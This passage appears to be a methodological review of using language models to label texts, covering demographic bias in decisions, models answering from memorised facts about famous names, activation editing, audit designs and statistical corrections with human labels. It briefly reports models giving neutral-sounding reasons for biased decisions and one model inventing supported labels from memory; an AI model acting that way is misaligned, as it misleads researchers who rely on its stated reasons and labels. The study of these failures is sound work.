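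In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured the effects of such instructions in more detail. They wrote 65 scenarios about a decision affecting a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and a ninth that mentioned neither race nor gender. They recorded the log odds of "yes" for each version and calculated the difference from the ninth, blind version.

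| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means that mentioning race and gender multiplied or divided the odds of "yes" by about 3.8. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three did partly reduce the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. With the rewritten version, there were no significant differences between groups, but the answers were still far from the blind ones.

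Both results can hold because an instruction can push the answers for all groups in the same direction. Qwen, for instance, said "yes" more readily on average after each of the first three instructions. Part of the extra distance may therefore come from the added wording itself, which the researchers could have checked by adding the instructions to the blind prompts too. A large change in the odds also may not change the decision if "yes" was already almost certain. Still, these results give users no reason to expect that an instruction will recover the answer the model would have given without the information.

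Asking for self-criticism is less well tested. After GPT-4o divided the words between Sara and John, Hills asked "could you be wrong?", and the model replied that its answer followed traditional gender roles. It gave similar replies in more than ten runs. This could help a person who reads the reply, but Hills did not measure whether the next set of labels was less biased. The reasons a model gives before it is questioned can't replace this check, because models in the tests by Karvonen and Marks gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

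### Removing the cue or editing the model

An explicit race or gender label cannot affect a model's answer if it isn't in the prompt. Christian and Mazor therefore gave the models a tool for rewriting a question without these details and sending it to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 used the tool in at most 35% of cases and Qwen in at most 30%. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its rewritten questions. A program that removes the details before the model sees them would be more dependable.

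As with masked company names, the remaining details can still reveal the information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to CVs without names, from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models again became biased. The university may suggest more than race, and deleting it would also remove a real qualification. Dialect is even harder to remove, because it runs through the whole text and translating it into standard English can lose meaning.

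Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity. They ran the models on invented cases about different groups and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, roughly a line inside the network along which activity for White and Black candidates differs. While the model reads a real CV, the method moves its activity to the midpoint of that line:

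**edited activity = activity − (position on the line − midpoint) × direction**

The edit takes place at every layer. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1, including in the experiment with universities. The invented cases did not resemble the CVs, so the method did not depend on similar examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1 to 3.7 points for Gemma 3. The method requires access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial models do not have.

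Deleting individual neurons has done much less. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a probe to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites using the internal activity of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons the probe read from reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons in the models themselves, the share of sentence pairs in which Llama gave the stereotyped version a higher probability fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-2's share fell from 56.0% to 55.9%. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

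D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons carry the same association, so the remaining ones still pass it on. Stereotypes were already detectable in the word representations that enter the first layer, and later layers can extract them from there again. This would also help explain why editing a whole direction at every layer worked better, though the two studies used different models and tests.

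## Measuring reliance on memory and correcting for it

The experiments described so far masked company names, swapped party names, moved definitions between categories and reworded famous tables. All of them follow the same procedure, which anyone can use to find out what a particular classifier relies on:

1. Decide which information should determine the label.
2. Change one source of information and keep everything else the same.
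3. Compare the labels for each item before and after the change.
4. Count the changes in each direction.

If the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, the user can remove that source or use a sample of human labels to correct the final estimate.

### True labels that the text doesn't support

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave models the text "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" and asked for the occupation stated or implied in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered "entertainment". The singer does work in entertainment, but the text neither states nor implies this, so the right answer was "cannot determine".

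Accuracy on ordinary data rarely reveals such errors, because the sources usually agree. A profile of a singer tends to mention singing, so a model gives the same label whether it uses the profile or its memory of the person. Mishra and colleagues note that the parts of a codebook also normally agree, with the category name, definition and solved examples supporting the same answer. An audit therefore has to make the sources conflict or remove one of them.

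Wang and Song put the names of 995 famous people into texts. Some texts contradicted facts about the famous person, for example by giving the name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out the person's job, age and country. They also ran the same texts with control names, including an invented name and names that shared only the famous person's first name or surname.

When the text contradicted the facts, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never gave the remembered answer. When the text left the facts out, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from memory. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered answer for famous names than for invented ones.

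| Prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Warning that inaccurate annotators will be removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for every specific label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder that the person only shares a famous name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the standard prompt, 354 of the 359 unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so nearly all of them would have passed a check against Wikidata. An audit that used only contradictory texts would also have missed the problem. The warning's effect is particularly concerning because a careful researcher might add a similar sentence to encourage accuracy.

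In texts where pronouns showed the person's gender, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while masking the name raised it to 100%.

### An audit of 400 statements

In an invented example, a researcher uses a model to classify 400 statements by organisations as supporting or opposing a new road toll. The label should depend only on the statement, not on the organisation's record. Human coders read the statements with the names hidden and label 220 "opposes" and 180 "supports". The model is given the names, and its labels match the coders' on 352 statements, or 88%.

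The researcher first lists everything in the prompt that could reveal the answer, such as the organisation's name, its web address or a tag from an earlier round of coding. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) recommends testing each field by removing it, changing it to match the right answer, and changing it to match a wrong one.

The audit also needs a baseline for random variation, because rewording the instructions can change labels by itself. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring how stable labels are across prompts with the same meaning. If rewording the instructions changes 8 of the 400 labels, an effect of about that size would not be evidence that the model relies on names.

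In the input-removed test, the model sees only the organisation's name and has to guess its position. It gets 284 right, or 71%, compared with 55% for always answering "opposes". The names are therefore informative, and the 88% can't be taken as evidence that the model read the statements. But this doesn't show that the model uses the names when it also has the text, and a low score wouldn't have shown that it ignores them. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise beliefs in stories, reports that two models did worse when they saw the cue without the story, but cautions that they may still have relied partly on the cue's wording.

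The name-only labels also show which statements are most useful to check, namely those where the name-only label is wrong. Suppose the model, given the full text, correctly classifies 264 of the 284 statements whose name-only label was right (93%) and 88 of the 116 whose name-only label was wrong (76%). This gap could mean that the model is relying on what it remembers about the organisations, but the 116 statements may also be harder to interpret, for example because organisations are guarded when they depart from their usual position.

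The researcher masks each name by replacing it with "the organisation", and 24 labels change. Of these, 13 go from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls only from 88% to 87.5%.

McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 376 labels that stayed the same. If masking had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n changes, of which s go in the less common direction, the exact p-value is:

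**p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] ÷ 2ⁿ**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 13 changes in one direction and 11 in the other, p is 0.84, so there is no evidence that masking affects accuracy.

The researcher then looks up each organisation's earlier position on tolls and checks which of the two labels matched it in each of the same 24 changes. The original label matched in 20 cases and the masked label in the other four, so p is now 0.0015. The names pull labels towards the organisations' earlier positions, but this doesn't show up in accuracy because organisations usually keep their earlier positions. This result would justify masking the names in a study of organisations that change their minds, although other details may still identify the organisation, as with masked company names.

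**Name swapped.** Every statement now appears twice, once under the name of a well-known opponent of tolls and once under the name of a well-known supporter. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar design to study models that compare two answers, giving each pair of answers both arrangements of the labels and keeping the rest of the prompt identical. The 400 pairs of results are:

| | Opponent's name: "opposes" | Opponent's name: "supports" |
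|---|---|---|
| **Supporter's name: "opposes"** | 214 | 6 |
| **Supporter's name: "supports"** | 24 | 156 |

Changing the name changes the label in 30 of the 400 pairs, 24 times in line with the named organisation's record and 6 times against it (p = 0.0014). The model labels 45% of the texts "supports" under the supporter's name and 40.5% under the opponent's. Because the text is the same in each pair, this is the best evidence of the three that the name itself affects the labels. The effect is limited, however, as the other 370 labels stay the same.

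The 4.5-point difference is not an estimate of the error in the original results, because the researcher chose two organisations with strong reputations, whereas the real statements come from a mixture of famous and obscure ones. Some swaps will also produce odd texts, such as one in which a cycling group worries about its lorries.

### How large an audit needs to be

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the audit was too small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, it comes to:

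**documents needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of labels that change − net shift²) ÷ net shift²**

If 6% of labels change and the net shift is 2 percentage points, the audit needs about 1,170 documents. If the net shift is 1 point, it needs about 4,700 documents. The 400 statements are enough for the swapped-name test but could easily miss a small effect on accuracy.

The formula assumes that the documents are independent. If 50 of the statements come from one association, they are closer to a single test of its name than to 50 separate tests. Kotawala compared the ten best models on a well-known benchmark and found that, when questions were treated as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

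When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by chance. To guard against this, Wang and Song used 300 of the famous people in their study to choose ten comparisons for each model, then tested those comparisons on the other 695. Among the first 300, GPT-5.6 Luna rated job applicants with famous names 0.36 points higher for leadership on a ten-point scale. Among the other 695, the difference was 0.15 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

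A report should give the changes in each direction as well as the net shift. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests conflicts between models' knowledge and the passages they are given, reports both for a comparison of two prompts on 902 questions. Switching from one prompt to the other led DeepSeek-V3 to start adopting a false answer on 22 questions and stop doing so on 5, a net rise of 1.9 percentage points (p = 0.002).

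### Correcting a total with human labels

A user may not be able to remove every unwanted influence, but can still correct the final estimate. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith recommend prediction-powered inference, which combines the model's labels for all the documents with human labels for a random sample.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 news articles as reports of a protest. Human coders label a random 400 of these articles without seeing the model's labels. In this sample, the model's share is 32% and the coders' is 25%. With 1 for "protest" and 0 for "no protest", the correction is:

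**corrected share = model's share of all documents + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample**

The mean difference is 25% − 32% = −7 percentage points, so the corrected share is 30% − 7% = 23%. This is lower than the coders' 25% because, by chance, the model labels a higher share of articles as protests in the sample (32%) than overall (30%).

The correction adds uncertainty, because the average error comes from only 400 articles. The margin for a 95% interval is:

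**margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the model's labels ÷ 10,000 + variance of the differences ÷ 400)**

Suppose the model and the coders disagree on 44 of the 400 articles. Only the model labels 36 of these "protest", and only the coders label the other 8 "protest". The variance of the differences is then about 0.105, and the margin is 3.3 points.

| Estimate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 29.1–30.9% |
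| 400 human labels alone | 25% | 20.8–29.2% |
| Corrected estimate | 23% | 19.7–26.3% |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the model's errors. The corrected interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone, and matching it without the model would take about 660 human labels. The benefit depends on the model's accuracy. If the model and the coders disagreed on 20% of the articles instead of 11%, with the same net difference, the corrected interval would be slightly wider than the one from human labels alone.

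This method works whatever causes the model's errors, including reliance on memory. However, it corrects only the total, not the individual labels. If names distort the labels mainly for famous organisations, a comparison between famous and obscure ones needs a separate correction for each group. The sample must also be random, and Halterman and Keith note that a human label can be used for fine-tuning or for correction, but not both.

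### When the human labels measure the wrong thing

The correction moves the model's estimate towards what the human coders would have found, so it fails if the coders apply the wrong concept. Suppose the researcher wants to count only peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence and the coders include riots. If riots account for 5 of the 23 percentage points, the right answer is about 18%, which lies outside the corrected interval. More human labels would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

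Halterman and Keith demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 events. A peaceful protest raises an outcome, such as the vote against the government, by 1 unit, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events, and the incomplete one doesn't mention them. Human labels for 1,000 of the events were enough to correct for the model's errors with the complete codebook, but with the incomplete one the estimate stayed wrong even as the model's own errors approached zero. The published settings imply that counting both kinds of event together would change the estimated effect from +1 to roughly −0.5.

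The human labels therefore matter more than the model's prompt. If the coders apply the right definition, the correction works even when the model's instructions are incomplete. Halterman and Keith nevertheless warn against relying on a definition that exists only in an expert's head. If the coders use the wrong definition when the model has been given the right one, the correction makes good labels worse.

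Human coders can also rely on memory, as the Austrian coders did when they saw a party's name. Wang and Song point out that coders who recognise a person may share the model's knowledge. If the labels should depend only on the text, the coders should work from masked documents too.

### Do models and people agree equally well?

These methods treat human labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts with the same codebooks. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

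On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were 0.29 to 0.44. The models also did worst on the texts that people disagreed about. On the easier tasks, they matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers should not automatically prefer a human label to a model's.

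The human standard was low because the three coders had no training or discussion before they started. Equal agreement can also hide a bias if people's differences cancel out while a model's differences all go in one direction, as GPT-4o's did when the SPÖ's name appeared in the Austrian statements.

The study mostly compares labels, not the conclusions that researchers draw from them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested conclusions directly, using 37 annotation tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. Across plausible choices of model and settings, model labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases, even with highly capable models. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported, so Nakamura and colleagues could reply that some of these cases reflect ambiguity. But researchers can't assume that similar agreement will produce the same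 findings.

For texts without a single right answer, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 17% of articles clearly report a protest and 12% are ambiguous, the share reporting a protest lies between 17% and 29%. They applied this to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. Even with a new codebook, they judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous, and different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The usual correction gave a much more precise estimate because it assumes every passage has one correct label.

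### Finding faults in the codebook

A clearer codebook can remove some of the ambiguity. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones got worse with the longer instructions.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* describes how to find the parts of a codebook that need rewriting. The researchers identify the categories with the most errors and the categories they are confused with, then read five to ten documents for each pattern. They attribute each error to the model, the human label, a faulty rule, or a question the codebook leaves open. They rewrite only the faulty rules and test the new version on other documents.

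The weakest category in the codebook for political violence in Pakistan was "other". Its entry said little about when to use it, and the entry for assassinations seemed to cover any body found with bullet wounds. The researchers rewrote both entries, so that an assassination now required evidence that the killer had singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The category for government attacks on civilians also had many errors, but the human coders had labelled nearly identical reports differently, so the researchers left its entry unchanged.

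These revisions also helped a second model. But in another codebook, about politicians who claim credit for European Union decisions, a revision designed for Gemma raised Gemma's F1 on one category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Such a change may compensate for one model's tendencies without making the rule clearer. According to the study, a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the human labels better, not that the new definition is better.

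### Using disagreement between models

Experts have little time, so it makes sense to show them the cases where their judgement matters most. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models apply an early codebook with 30 categories to 6,595 remarks by maths tutors. They consulted two education experts about the remarks on which the models disagreed, and another model then revised the codebook. The table shows how closely the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks.

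| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by a model without expert advice | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited a model's revisions (better version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version, after six more months | 57.8% | |

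Disagreement alone didn't improve the codebook, because the model had no information about which side the experts would take. Experts helped much more by deciding disputed cases than by editing a model's text.

The two experts had already finished the six-month project and knew the categories well when they explained their labels, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. They had also produced the labels used in the test. The three forms of advice came in a fixed order, with labelling last, and changed different numbers of entries. The study covers only one project, but it is good evidence that experts can convey their knowledge to a model better through hard cases than through the codebook they wrote.

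The studies differ on what disagreement means. He, Zhou and colleagues treat the experts' answer as correct, while Nakamura and colleagues see disagreement between models as a sign that there may be no single correct answer. In their small test, pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least and 60% of the time on those where they disagreed most. Reading the disputed cases one by one, as in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, is a sensible way to decide which view applies.

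None of this reveals an error that all the models share. Their ratings of news sites carry the same risk. If every model has learned that the hauliers' association opposes tolls, they may all label its guarded statement "opposes", and because they agree, no expert will see it. Swapping the name or having people label a random sample can expose a shared error. Cases chosen because the models disagree can't replace the random sample, since they are harder than average and would distort the correction.
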